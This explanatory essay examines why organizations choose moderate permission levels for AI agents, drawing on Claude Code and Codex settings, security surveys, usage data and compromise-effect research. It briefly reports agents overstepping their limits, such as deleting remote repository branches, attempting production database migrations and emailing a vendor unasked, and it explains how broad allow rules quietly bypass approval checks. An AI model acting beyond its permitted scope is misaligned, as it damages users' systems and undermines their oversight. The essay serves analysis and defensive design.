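# Why organizations pick middling default permission levels for AI systems

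## What is a permission level, and what makes one middling?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by using tools. OpenAI's glossary for Codex, its coding agent, describes an agent as a worker that "reasons over context, uses tools, and completes a task". The model only produces text. To see a file, it writes a request naming a tool and its inputs. Ordinary software around the model runs the request and returns the result as more text. The model then uses that result to write its next request, and this sometimes continues for hundreds of rounds. The software can run a request, refuse it, or hold it until a person answers, and permissions determine which of these it does.

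A permission level is a setting that determines what an agent may access and which actions it may take without asking. Any organization that deploys agents has at least one, even if nobody chose it deliberately. The common claim that teams pick a moderate level and apply it to everything is hard to test, because "moderate" can mean at least three things, and a level can be moderate in one sense and dangerously permissive in another.

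### What a permission level fixes

Scope is the data, tools and systems that an agent can reach. An approval rule determines which actions must wait for a person's consent. If an agent has no password for the customer database, it cannot change that database, even if a person approves every request. Once it has the password, only the approval rule and the model's own behaviour protect the data.

Saltzer and Schroeder drew this distinction in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They used "domain" for the set of objects that a user or program can currently access directly. An approval prompt is what they called a "prescript", a rule that someone must follow before getting access, which creates "an opportunity for human judgment about the need for access".

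The same paper contains the principle of least privilege, which security engineers still use to judge permissions. It holds that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job"; Shostack + Friends Blog's *Star Wars and the Principle of Least Privilege* (2005) has the full passage. Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason was to limit the damage from accidents and errors, which applies fairly well to agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's internal log of misbehaving agents. One agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, and another attempted migrations (changes to a database's structure) on a production database. Anthropic attributes these to overeagerness, meaning that the model took initiative the user had not intended.

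Least privilege means granting only the access a task needs, so it doesn't favor a middling level. A job that only involves reading gets read access and nothing else, while a database migration gets permission to change the database. Granting more than that is over-permissioning, and a team can do it even with a setting that looks cautious.

A permission also has a duration. OpenAI's approval card for connected apps in ChatGPT can offer "Allow once", which covers only the action at hand. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a person can answer "Yes, and don't ask again" to a command. The program saves that answer in a project settings file as an allow rule, which lets a class of actions run without a prompt. As allow rules accumulate, an initially strict level can become broad without anyone choosing a different one. Anthropic's engineers report that many users who approve actions by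 hand also set up blanket rules for convenience, including rules that let the agent run any shell command.

Restrictions can also lapse. In one of Claude Code's modes, a user can type "don't push" and an automated reviewer (a model that decides in place of a person) will block matching actions. The reviewer rereads the conversation to find that instruction, so the restriction can be lost when the program condenses a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a written deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

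### Two current menus

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six modes for Claude Code.

| Mode | What runs without a prompt | Anthropic's suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reads only | Sensitive work |
| Accept edits | Reads, file edits and common file commands | Code that the user is reviewing anyway |
| Plan | Reads, plus commands that an automated reviewer approves where one is available; normally no edits until a person accepts the plan | Exploring code before changing it |
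| Auto | Everything, subject to the automated reviewer's checks | Long tasks |
| Don't ask | Only tools that someone approved in advance; the program refuses the rest | Scripts and automated pipelines |
| Bypass permissions | Everything, with a few exceptions | Isolated containers and virtual machines only |

These modes don't form a neat scale from strict to loose. "Don't ask" never prompts the user, but it is among the strictest modes because the program blocks any action it would otherwise have asked about. The number of prompts is therefore a poor measure of how much freedom an agent has.

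A default, or preset, is the setting that applies when nobody has chosen another. Anthropic has replaced Manual with auto mode as the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions. The configuration value for Manual is still `default`, so a settings file containing `"defaultMode": "default"` selects Manual rather than auto mode.

A Claude Code mode is also only part of a permission level, because it mostly determines the approval rule. Scope depends on whether the user has put the agent in a sandbox (a barrier the operating system enforces around the commands an agent runs) or a container. Two teams can both use auto mode while one team's agent runs in a sealed container and the other's has the company's cloud credentials.

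OpenAI's Codex has separate settings for what the agent can touch and when it must ask, which course slides from UT Austin call "two orthogonal knobs". OpenAI's *Sandbox* lists three common sandbox modes. "Read-only" lets the agent inspect files, "workspace-write" also lets it edit files and run routine commands inside the project folder, and "danger-full-access" removes these limits. The three common approval policies are "untrusted" (ask before any command outside a trusted set), "on-request" (ask before crossing the sandbox boundary) and "never".

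That makes nine combinations, but the product steers people toward a few. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* recommends workspace-write with on-request approval for folders under version control, where a developer can undo a bad edit, and read-only for other folders. OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions") describes a menu with "Ask for approval" (which OpenAI recommends for most tasks), an automatic review mode, and "Full access". Automatic review, which OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan* calls "Approve for me", keeps the same workspace boundary and changes only who answers the requests. In the desktop app, the menu shows only "Ask for approval" until the user enables the other two in the settings.

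Teams that want finer control can define their own permissions. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes named profiles, still in beta, in which a team might make one folder writable, hide the files that hold passwords, and allow network access to a short list of sites.

### Who sets the level, and who can overrule whom

The vendor ships a preset. An administrator can change it for the whole organization, a team can commit a settings file to its code repository, and an individual can choose a mode for one session or for every session on a machine.

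Anthropic ranks the sources of Claude Code's settings from strongest to weakest: the organization's managed settings, options that a user types at launch, a user's private settings for one project, the team's shared settings for that project, and the user's own general settings. Permission rules from these sources, however, add up instead of replacing one another, and a deny rule blocks an action in every mode. The team's shared settings cannot start anyone's session in auto or bypass mode. Presumably Anthropic did not want people who download a stranger's code to start in a riskier mode that the stranger chose.

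An administrator's choice can be a starting point or a ceiling, and the difference affects how to interpret any evidence about "company defaults". OpenAI's *Managed configuration* distinguishes the two for Codex. "Managed defaults" are starting values that users can change during a session and that return at the next launch, while users cannot override "requirements". However, Codex runs without the cloud-managed requirements if it has no valid saved copy and cannot fetch them. Internally, OpenAI turns on automatic review and permits only the read-only and workspace-write sandboxes, so its staff cannot choose full access. Claude Code also separates the two, so an administrator who sets Manual as the starting mode needs another setting to prevent users from switching to auto.

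The tools also differ in how easily an organization can give teams different settings. Codex administrators can assign separate requirements to separate groups of users. According to Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings*, the Claude Code web console applies one policy to everyone and cannot yet target a group, so administrators who want different policies have to deliver different files or device profiles to different people, or run a gateway server. Some organizations may therefore have a single permission level for all their agents or tasks, however much the risks differ, simply because the console made that easiest.

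### Three meanings of "middling"

A permission level can be middling because of its position among the available options. A middle level in this sense lies between "ask about everything" and "ask about nothing", letting routine actions run and holding back others by a general rule. Its position depends on the other options. In the same article, Anthropic's engineers put manual prompts "in the middle", between sandboxing and no checks at all, and then call auto mode "a middle ground" between manual review and no guardrails. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) calls auto mode "a middle path". OpenAI uses "middle ground" for a Codex policy that shows some kinds of prompt and automatically rejects others. Workspace-write is the middle one of three sandbox modes, but the same boundary with human approval is the most cautious of the three choices in OpenAI's shorter menu.

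A level can also be middling in the harm it is likely to cause. For each kind of action that runs unchecked, multiply how often the agent does it by the chance that it goes wrong and by the cost when it does; the sum is the expected harm. Suppose a small retailer has an agent that reads files, edits them, emails customers and changes the live order database, with these invented figures:

| Action | Times a week | Chance that one goes wrong | Cost when it does | Expected loss a week |
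|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $10 | $1 |
| Edit a file | 200 | 1 in 100 | $10 | $20 |
| Email a customer | 50 | 1 in 100 | $200 | $100 |
| Change the live database | 5 | 1 in 100 | $50,000 | $2,500 |

With no checks, the retailer should expect to lose $2,621 a week, about 95% of it from five database changes. We can generously assume that a person who gets a prompt catches every mistake.

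Suppose the retailer can have the agent ask about every action, ask only before going outside the connected systems, or never ask. The retailer has connected both the mailbox and the database because the agent needs them for its work, so the middle option allows all four actions without asking, and the expected loss is still $2,621. Something similar can happen in Codex. Under the usual preset, the network is off, and a shell command that sends mail or alters a remote database needs approval. If a user turns on network access for the workspace, such commands can run without a prompt. People have ordinary reasons to turn it on. For example, the sample configuration in the UT Austin slides does so with the comment that "installs fail without it".

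The mismatch works in the other direction as well. If the retailer picks "never ask" but withholds the database password and the ability to send mail, only reads and edits remain, and the expected loss drops to $21. This is an extreme setting with very little harm in it, and it is the reasoning behind Anthropic's advice to keep bypass mode inside isolated machines. (The agent also gets less done, of course.)

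In the remaining sense, a "middling" policy applies one moderate rule to unlike actions. If the retailer had a person check every second action, whatever it was, the policy would require about 630 prompts a week and leave an expected loss of about $1,310. That policy is moderate, but it's a bad one. A rule that allows reads, edits and emails without asking but requires approval for every database change would need five prompts a week and leave an expected loss of $121. An outsider who noticed only that the agent sometimes asks and sometimes doesn't might call both policies moderate, although the better one either always or never asks about a given type of action.

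Real middle levels are less crude than checking every second action. Claude Code's auto mode lets most file edits in the project run, sends most riskier actions to the reviewer, and by default blocks production deployments and migrations. A team that picks auto mode for everything therefore still gets some sorting of actions, but the vendor decides how they are sorted. Anthropic warns that the reviewer may let a risky action through when it lacks context about the user's environment. For example, it may not know which of the retailer's databases is live unless somebody has described the setup.

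Organizations might settle on a moderate level for any of three reasons. People may favour an option because it lies between two others, which researchers call the compromise effect. They may keep whatever the vendor or administrator preselected, which is the default effect. Or teams may think per-action assessment, which means judging the risk of each kind of action separately and setting its permission accordingly, isn't worth the work.

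The compromise effect concerns only where an option sits among the choices offered. The default effect would keep a team at an extreme preset just as firmly as at a moderate one. The effort of assessment can explain why a team has one rule for everything, but not why that rule would be moderate. None of the three gives any reason to expect the harm to be moderate.

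## Do organizations in fact settle in the middle?

All three explanations assume that organizations settle on a moderate permission level. In one survey, about half of respondents described a roughly moderate approval process for their agents. The agents' access appears much broader, though, and Claude Code records show many users far from a moderate level. Almost nobody has measured the other part of the claim, which is that a team applies one level to all its agents or tasks.

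### What teams report about approval

The closest thing to a direct count is Nylas' *2026 The State of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of 1,026 developers, product managers and technology leaders. PPC Land's *Agentic AI is already in production* reports that slightly more than half of respondents (52.6%) chose the middle option, in which agents handle some actions automatically and need approval for others. A substantial minority (38.1%) required approval for every action, and 4% let agents act with no approval.

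The retailer in the earlier example could give that answer whether it checks every second action or only database changes. So we can't tell from the 52.6% how many teams have a single moderate rule.

Answers to another of Nylas's questions suggest that people do distinguish between actions. Asked what they would trust an agent to do without approval, 64.9% of respondents chose sending internal reminders, 54.6% scheduling meetings, 49.1% emailing customers, 45.0% updating internal records, and 29.9% changing system settings. This order only roughly follows the likely harm. Slightly more respondents would trust an agent to email customers than to update internal records, although a company can usually correct its own records and cannot unsend an email. What respondents say they would trust an agent to do may also differ from what their settings permit.

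The same respondents gave answers that are hard to reconcile. When Nylas asked which descriptions matched their organization's current use of agents, 58.7% picked autonomous systems that run complex workflows "without human intervention". Since 90.7% also reported one of the two arrangements with human approval, at least 49% of the sample must have given both answers. Some may have read the questions loosely. Others may have several agents, some that run alone and some that wait for a person's approval, and so have no single permission level. Only 48% said they were actively building such agents, so some answers may describe plans.

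G2's *Bounded Autonomy* reports proportions similar to Nylas's, based on 303 interviews with business professionals. G2, a software review site, put 54% in a group where people review only the exceptions, 39% where they review everything, and 7% where there are checkpoints for high-stakes decisions. The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because G2 asked about AI use in general, and reviewing a finished output is different from approving an action before it happens.

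G2 also used AI to sort the transcripts into categories, and some of its figures conflict. In its opening advice to software vendors, G2 says 42% of organizations let agents run core workflows unsupervised. In the body of the report, 42% is the share who said autonomous agents were still several years away from core workflows.

The interviews are more useful on sensitive work. G2 found that 77% of respondents allowed AI only to assist with it, with a person approving the result, and another 17% allowed AI no autonomy. If most organizations review only exceptions in routine work but require approval in sensitive work, they have at least two permission levels. This is some of the better evidence that teams don't apply one setting to everything, although it depends on what people said in interviews lasting 4 to 32 minutes.

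Answers like these also go out of date quickly. PYMNTS (2026) reported that nearly all the firms it surveyed in August 2025 refused to give agents any meaningful authority, and that by November nearly 40% of product leaders would allow some. A team that looked moderate in one month might have looked strict or lax in the other.

### How much the agents can reach

Surveys about access show a different pattern. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026), written for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reported that 53% of organizations used human approval or review for high-impact agent actions. In the same survey, 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than their tasks need.

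Those two answers are compatible because an approval rule is separate from an agent's scope. Baron also asked how organizations determine an agent's access. Only 18% said it came from the agent's own permissions, while 23% said the agent used the permissions of the person making the request and 11% said it used a shared account. (Another 25% named predefined rules, 16% were unsure, and 4% said nobody had explicitly limited the access.) Suppose an accounts clerk asks an agent to summarize last month's invoices. If the agent runs with the clerk's permissions, it can also pay invoices. The company may require approval for payments and sincerely call its policy moderate, but the agent's scope still includes everything the clerk is permitted to do.

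The 74% figure calls for some caution because respondents agreed with a general statement about AI agents, and 53 of the 74 percentage points came from people who agreed only "somewhat". Nobody compared the agents' permissions with their tasks.

Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research firm, asked 202 technology and security leaders more specifically about practice. According to Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research*, 94% were confident that their agents did not have more access than needed, but only 33% gave agents least-privilege access. TechInformed reports that the 94% were "very or somewhat confident" and that the 33% said new agents received only the access required for their task. Another 38% gave new agents broad standing access and reviewed it periodically.

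If 94% were confident and 67% did not provision by least privilege, at least 61% of respondents were in both groups. These respondents may have meant different things by "more access than needed". A manager may think broad access is necessary because nobody knows in advance what an agent will be asked to do, or may trust the periodic reviews to remove the excess. Christopher Steffen, who wrote the EMA report, gave a simpler explanation in Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*: "The gap is between what's written down and what's enforced."

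EMA also asked respondents when they check an agent's authorization. About 34% did so when the agent attempted a specific action, 38% relied on periodic policy reviews, and 21% relied on standing permissions. Teams in the last two groups don't judge each action as it comes, but their permission levels are not necessarily moderate, because standing permissions can be very narrow or very broad.

Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) found a similar gap between confidence and practice. Among 292 executives, 95% were confident that their organization could detect AI acting outside its intended scope, while 34% said it always applied the same security controls to agents as to people. The comparison is loose, since an organization could have good reasons to control agents differently.

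The widely quoted figure that 53% of organizations have had AI agents exceed their intended permissions is less relevant than it seems. It appears in a press release, the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026). The page for the full report, the Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), specifies that 53% said this happened "occasionally or sometimes". Only 8% said it never happened, so the share that had seen it at least once could be well above 53%.

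Either way, the question was about how agents behaved. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026), the example of a violation is a purchasing agent that was supposed to suggest vendors and instead emailed one for a quote. Over-permissioning or an ambiguous instruction can cause this. A company could see such violations under a strict permission level, a moderate one or none, and agents allowed to do anything would have few boundaries to cross.

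Nearly all these surveys have a sponsor with something to sell.

| Survey | Who answered | Who paid, and what the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|
| Nylas | 1,026 people in technical and product roles, mostly in the United States, December 2025 | Nylas: email and calendar connections for software, including agents |
| G2 | 303 business professionals, by interview | G2: software reviews and research for vendors |
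| Baron | 228 IT and security professionals, January 2026 | Aembit: access management for agents |
| EMA, reported by Cequence Security | 202 IT and security leaders at organizations with at least 1,000 employees | Cequence: security for applications and agents |
| Cloud Security Alliance | 445 IT and security professionals, September and November 2025 | Zenity: security and governance for agents |
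| Okta | 292 executives and 492 other workers, March 2026 | Okta: identity and access management |

Aembit and Zenity also helped write the questionnaires they paid for. The companies that sell access controls report that access is out of control, while Nylas, which gains when firms connect agents to more systems, reports sensible, gradual adoption. The choice of questions probably explains part of this difference, though I would not conclude that the answers are false.

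Opsin, which sells governance tools for workplace AI, examined companies' production environments instead of asking people about them. Barchart (2026) carried its announcement, which covers eight industries between March 2025 and June 2026. AlgeriaTech reports Opsin's central finding that 60% of the agents provisioned beyond default settings had "allow-all" access. If a fifth of a company's agents were provisioned beyond the default, this would be 12% of all its agents. The finding suggests that people who leave a preset often skip the intermediate steps and grant everything. Opsin also found that employees without an engineering background had built 67% of the agents, so many of these grants probably came from people whose job is not managing access.

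### A million tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the largest published sample of what agents do at work. The sample contains 998,481 tool calls, each a request by a model to use a tool. They came from Anthropic's public API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models. Anthropic's model Claude classified each call from its context and judged that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement, that 73% had a human involved in some way, and that 0.8% were irreversible.

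This is a poor guide to how many organizations are moderate, even though it looks like moderation, because it counts calls rather than organizations. Suppose one company's coding agent makes 900 calls while a person watches, and ten other companies' support agents make ten calls each with nobody watching. A human is then involved in 90% of the calls but at only one of the eleven companies. Anthropic notes that its sample gives more weight to long sequences of calls, such as repeated file edits, and software engineering accounts for nearly half of the sample.

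The classifications are uncertain too. When Anthropic checked some by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it reported that no human was involved, but it sometimes reported a human where there was none, so the company treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound. On the other hand, a customer may have safeguards that can't be seen from the API. "At least one safeguard" also covers anything from a sealed container to a single blocked command.

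The 0.8% figure for irreversible actions, about 8,000 calls in the sample, is reassuring only if those actions cause small losses. In the retailer example, database changes made up 0.4% of the week's actions but about 95% of the expected loss.

Human involvement also varied with the complexity of the task. Anthropic found it in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. A team that matched oversight to risk would often supervise complex tasks more closely, though complex tasks aren't always dangerous. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom.

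Anthropic has better evidence on the effect of experience from Claude Code, where it can follow users over time. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Anthropic interprets this as trust building steadily, but notes that the default at the time required manual approval, so some users may have just been changing the setting to suit their preferences.

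The rise may also partly reflect who keeps using the tool very heavily. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published in mid-February, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent) compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have switched from approving actions in advance to watching the agent and stepping in. This permission level is at the permissive end, even if the amount of oversight could be called moderate, because the agent doesn't have to wait for anyone, and an interruption comes too late if the agent has already deleted the database.

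### Allow rules and bypassed checks

Over 40% of sessions used full automatic approval, and Anthropic's later data on settings files suggest that many of the rest also belong at the permissive end rather than in the middle. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands.

How much such a rule permits depends on its wording. A rule for one test command allows very little. The rule `Bash(python:*)` lets the agent run any Python program without a prompt, and since the agent can write the program itself, it can delete files, read passwords or send data to another computer. Anthropic regards rules like this as essentially the same as allowing every command. It says 5% allow any shell command outright and another 43% have rules for Python or similar interpreters.

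It is unclear from the wording whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are percentages of all active users, 48% had let the agent do almost anything, and almost nobody who wrote a rule wrote only narrow ones. If they are percentages of users who had written a rule, about 24% of all users had given the agent that much freedom. Even 24% is a large share, and the share of users with an allow rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

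A person with such a rule may still be in Manual mode, the strictest of Claude Code's ordinary interactive modes. The user sees frequent prompts about file edits and unfamiliar commands, and could truthfully report in a survey that some actions are automatic and others need approval. That answer suggests moderate access, even though the agent can do nearly anything by running a Python script.

Other users openly gave up the checks, starting a quarter of interactive sessions in bypass mode. Anthropic also says that 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, but that figure counts people who turned off nearly every check together with people who saved one possibly harmless rule, so it is a poor measure of how permissive users are. The 25% figure is clearer, but it counts sessions, not users, so it gives heavy users more weight. Some of those sessions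 presumably ran in the isolated containers for which Anthropic recommends the mode. Anthropic published all these figures to explain why it was replacing manual approval with auto mode, and they suit that argument.

Outsiders can check part of this because some developers publish their settings files, often by accident. UpGuard (2026), a security company, collected 18,470 personal Claude Code settings files from public GitHub repositories. It found that 14.5% let the agent run any Python program, 2.6% let it open a shell and run anything, and 22.2% let it use the command that deletes files. Only 1.1% contained any deny rule. Developers who publish these normally private files may be less careful than most, which would raise the percentages that allow these actions.

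UpGuard also warned that 29.0% of the files allowed `find`, a search command that can launch other programs. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) found that this warning is mistaken, because Claude Code doesn't automatically approve the forms of `find` that run other commands or delete files, even when a rule appears to allow them. Kapner and colleagues, from Red Hat and Ben-Gurion University, had made the same error in their own scanner and removed 62 findings after correcting it.

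They found a broad grant to run commands in 2.5% of 2,660 public repositories with an agent setup, which suggests much more caution than UpGuard's results. But most of those repositories had no settings file that could hold such a grant. Among the 533 that had settings or hooks (scripts that run at fixed points in an agent's work), the share was 12.6%, not far below UpGuard's figure for Python alone. Neither study shows what happens on a developer's machine, where private rules may add to the published ones and an administrator's policy may override them.

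Anthropic's count from active users may be several times higher than either. One plausible reason is that other people see published settings. A colleague may object to a shared rule that lets an agent run anything, while a private settings file gains rules one click at a time and its owner may never read it. UpGuard notes that Claude Code sometimes offers to save a rule covering a command with any arguments, so a user can create a very broad rule by accepting a suggestion.

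### A middle, a split or a label

Independent researchers have found that some people take permission decisions seriously. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners, 13 of them at companies with more than 500 employees, and surveyed 115 more. Participants based their decisions on what the action could affect, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where it was running. They were comfortable with limited, low-risk access and set stricter limits on sensitive data, privileged access and destructive commands.

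This is hard to reconcile with thousands of settings files that contain no deny rule, or with a quarter of sessions starting in bypass mode. The discrepancy may arise partly because Salerno and colleagues recruited some participants through their professional network and relied on self-reports. But both findings could also be true of the same person. A developer might think carefully about a Python command, approve it and save the rule, after which the program never prompts for approval of Python commands again. Salerno and colleagues warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the approvals may come from fatigue.

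Whether organizations settle in the middle depends on what one counts. The middle is the most common approval rule that organizations report, at a little over half in the Nylas survey, and I see no strong reason to doubt that. But most of EMA's respondents said they did not limit new agents' access to what the task required, which is hard to call middling. Coding agents are the best-documented case, and they are closer to a split. A large group of sessions starts without checks, and many apparently supervised users have allow rules that remove much of the supervision.

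The evidence that organizations choose a single level is the weakest. G2's interviews and Nylas's questions about particular actions both suggest that people want different risks treated differently. Baron found that only 22% of organizations applied their access rules to agents "very consistently", and that usually no single department was responsible for the job. Security led in 28% of organizations, developers in 21% and IT in 19%. A company like that may have a dozen permission levels without having assessed any of them. Their average would be moderate, even if no team had chosen that level.

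The usage records can't show whether organizations settle in the middle, because they count calls, sessions and individual users, and a company may have thousands of each. In June 2026 Claude Code's default was still Manual, so users who started sessions in bypass mode had gone from the strictest ordinary mode to the loosest, skipping several in between, unless an administrator had made the choice for them. Without the share of sessions that started in those intermediate modes, it's hard to say how many people chose one.

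## Do people choose the middle option because it is in the middle?

A team may settle on a moderate permission level because of the compromise effect, an option's gain in popularity when it becomes the middle one in the set on offer. Because the effect is a change, a high share on its own is not evidence for it. The 52.6% of Nylas's respondents who described a middle approval rule may all have had good reasons for it. (The question also put a moderate answer between two extreme ones, which might have attracted people who weren't sure what their company did.)

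To tell whether people choose an option because it is in the middle, a researcher has to offer them the same option alongside different alternatives. Marketing researchers have done this since the 1980s with cameras, calculators and toothpaste, and an option is usually chosen more often when it is in the middle. It is much less clear how far those results apply to permission levels.

### The camera experiment

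In *Choice in Context* (1992), Simonson and Tversky asked students to choose between Minolta cameras, showing them pictures, descriptions and prices from a store catalogue. A group of 106 chose between two cameras, and a group of 115 chose between three.

| Camera | Price | Share with two on offer | Share with three on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-370 | $169.99 | 50% | 22% |
| Maxxum 3000i | $239.99 | 50% | 57% |
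| Maxxum 7000i | $469.99 | not offered | 21% |

Among the students who didn't choose the most expensive camera, 72% (57/(57+22)) chose the middle one, compared with 50% in the other group.

We would expect the reverse if every student arrived with a fixed ranking of all three cameras. Adding the 7000i would attract only the students who ranked it first, and nobody would have a reason to switch between the other two. Someone who wants the most advanced camera would probably take the 3000i if the 7000i were missing, so the 7000i should draw mainly from the 3000i. If all 21% came from there, the 3000i would keep 29% against the cheapest camera's 50%, and its share among students choosing either of those two would fall to 37%. Even if all 21% came from the cheapest camera, which would be odd, that share would reach only 50/(50+29), or 63%.

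The observed 72% is above that ceiling, so some students who would have bought the cheapest camera when offered two seem to have bought the middle one when offered three. The middle camera's rise from 50% to 57% of all buyers could easily be chance in groups this small, but its gain against the cheapest camera is much harder to explain by chance.

The effect also appears when nobody can choose the extra option. In *Choice Based on Reasons*, Simonson (1989) offered students two calculator batteries, one lasting 12 hours with a 2% chance of corrosion and one lasting 14 hours with a 4% chance. With only these two listed, 43% chose the 14-hour battery. The share was 60% when the list also showed a 16-hour battery with a 6% chance of corrosion, marked as unavailable.

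Permission menus can have a similar effect. If an administrator blocks full access but the menu still shows it in grey, the next-loosest setting may look like a compromise. Codex's desktop app avoids this, perhaps unintentionally, by hiding its looser choices at first.

The battery test was part of a study of 372 students. Across five kinds of product, an option's share was on average 17.5 percentage points higher when it was in the middle, and nine of the eleven comparisons were statistically significant. For example, a calculator with 16 functions had a 48% share as the middle option and a 26% share as the simplest of three.

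### Why the middle gains

Simonson and Tversky base their explanation on loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. They suggest that people treat an option's disadvantages relative to the other options as losses, and its advantages as gains. An option at one end of the range has a large disadvantage relative to the option at the other end, so people are reluctant to choose it. Simonson and Tversky call this reluctance extremeness aversion.

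For example, suppose the three cameras increase in quality and price in equal steps. Each step of advantage, whether higher quality or lower price, counts as +1, and each step of disadvantage counts as −2.

With only the two cheaper cameras, each is one step better than the other in one respect and one step worse in the other, so each scores +1 − 2 = −1 and they tie. When the third camera is added, the cheapest still scores −1 against the middle one. Against the most expensive, it is two steps cheaper and two steps lower in quality, so it scores +2 − 4 = −2, for a total of −3. The most expensive camera also totals −3. The middle camera is one step from each of the others, so it totals −2 and has the highest score, although it is neither the cheapest nor the best quality.

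People might also choose the middle option because they can infer something from the menu about what other people want. *Extending Compromise Effect Models to Complex Buying Situations and Other Context Effects* (Kivetz, Netzer and Srinivasan, 2004) describes an account in which shoppers don't know exactly what they want but know roughly how their tastes compare with other people's. If the range on offer reflects what most people want, a shopper with average tastes can reasonably choose the middle option.

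Simonson and Tversky have evidence against the idea that people choose a middle camera because they infer from the range what suits a typical buyer. In a repeat of the experiment, students looked over five cameras before choosing from two or three, so everyone had the same information about the market, and the middle option's advantage remained. The inference is more plausible for permission levels, because a company deploying its first agent knows very little about what usually goes wrong, while the vendor has seen many deployments. An administrator who thinks "we're about as cautious as most firms" and takes the middle setting is relying on the vendor to have built a sensible range, which it may not have done.

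People do seem to think about the choice when they pick the middle option. Simonson asked 23 graduate students to think aloud as they chose, and dropped two who kept forgetting to speak. When students picked the middle option, 71% of their spoken deliberations were longer than the median, compared with 32% when they picked another option. They were also more likely to say the decision was hard. Many then gave the option's position as their reason, with remarks like "I'll take the middle alternative."

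The compromise effect therefore differs from the idea that teams skip per-action assessment because it takes too much work. A team could compare its options at length, fail to reach a clear preference, and use the middle position to break the tie. But UCLA Anderson Review's *Consumers Habitually Seek the Middle Ground* describes a later review in which Simonson, Aner Sela and Sanjay Sood argue that avoiding extremes is partly an ingrained habit. Both could be true, since someone can deliberate and still fall back on a habit.

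### Does fear of blame push people to the middle?

The middle level looks like the safest choice for an administrator's own reputation, whether or not it is the safest for the company's data. An administrator who removes all approval requirements will have to justify that decision after an accident, while developers will complain if every action needs approval.

Simonson similarly argued that people who don't know what their evaluators prefer can limit the worst possible mismatch by choosing the middle option. He therefore predicted a stronger compromise effect among people who expected others to evaluate their choices.

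The evidence for this is mixed. In a pilot with 147 students, Simonson told some of them that the class would evaluate their choices and might ask for justifications. The effect was significantly stronger in that group than among students promised confidentiality. In the main study of 372 students, the difference averaged only 2.6 percentage points and was not significant.

The instruction may have been too weak. Even the students who got the warning rated their chance of having to justify a choice at only 4.2 out of 10, against 2.2 for the others. When Simonson looked only at students from his own university, where the warning had worked better, the difference was significant. This is weak support because it comes from a subgroup analysis done after the overall test found no significant difference. Kivetz and colleagues cite the 1989 paper, along with a later one, as showing that evaluation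 strengthens the effect, but the main study doesn't support such a firm statement.

Simonson also asked 100 other students to predict how a class would react to particular choices. The students expected middle options to draw less criticism, but not to be easier to justify. A middle option isn't the best at anything, so it's hard to say what is good about it. When asked whom they would sooner criticize, 65 students picked a person who tends to avoid middle options, and 35 picked a person who tends to choose them. Some said the second kind of person was "wishy washy" or "settling for mediocrity".

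If this carries over to permission levels, the middle should appeal most to administrators who expect others to judge the setting without discussing it. The effect might be weaker or absent when administrators must give their reasons in a formal review. It also depends on whether the administrator knows what the reviewers want. Someone whose security chief dislikes unattended agents doesn't have to guess and will presumably choose a strict level.

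### When people avoid only one extreme

The camera buyers moved away from the cheap end when the range grew, but buyers don't always avoid both ends. Simonson and Tversky call it "polarization" when people avoid the extreme on one attribute but not on the other. In *Extremeness Aversion and Attribute Balance Effects in Choice* (2004), Chernev notes that researchers have attributed this asymmetry to one attribute mattering more.

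In Simonson and Tversky's study of cassette players, students choosing between a $39.99 Emerson and a top Sony at $149.99 split 51% to 49%. When a mid-range Sony at $64.99 was also available, 9% chose the Emerson, 48% the mid-range Sony and 43% the top one. Most of the middle option's share came from the Emerson. Students minded having the worst quality much more than paying the highest price.

For an agent's permission level, the two attributes might be safety and productivity. "Ask about everything" is the worst for productivity because the agent keeps stopping, and "ask about nothing" is the worst for safety. The shares in the table come from the camera and cassette experiments and illustrate what each pattern would look like. Nobody has measured these shares for permission levels.

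| What teams put first | Ask about everything | Middle level | Ask about nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (compromise) | 22% | 57% | 21% |
| Safety (polarization) | 43% | 48% | 9% |
| Productivity (polarization) | 9% | 48% | 43% |

A bank that puts safety first would rarely choose "ask about nothing" but wouldn't avoid "ask about everything". A start-up in a hurry would do the reverse. In both polarized rows, the middle level is still the most popular, but nearly as many teams choose one extreme, which the most common answer alone doesn't show.

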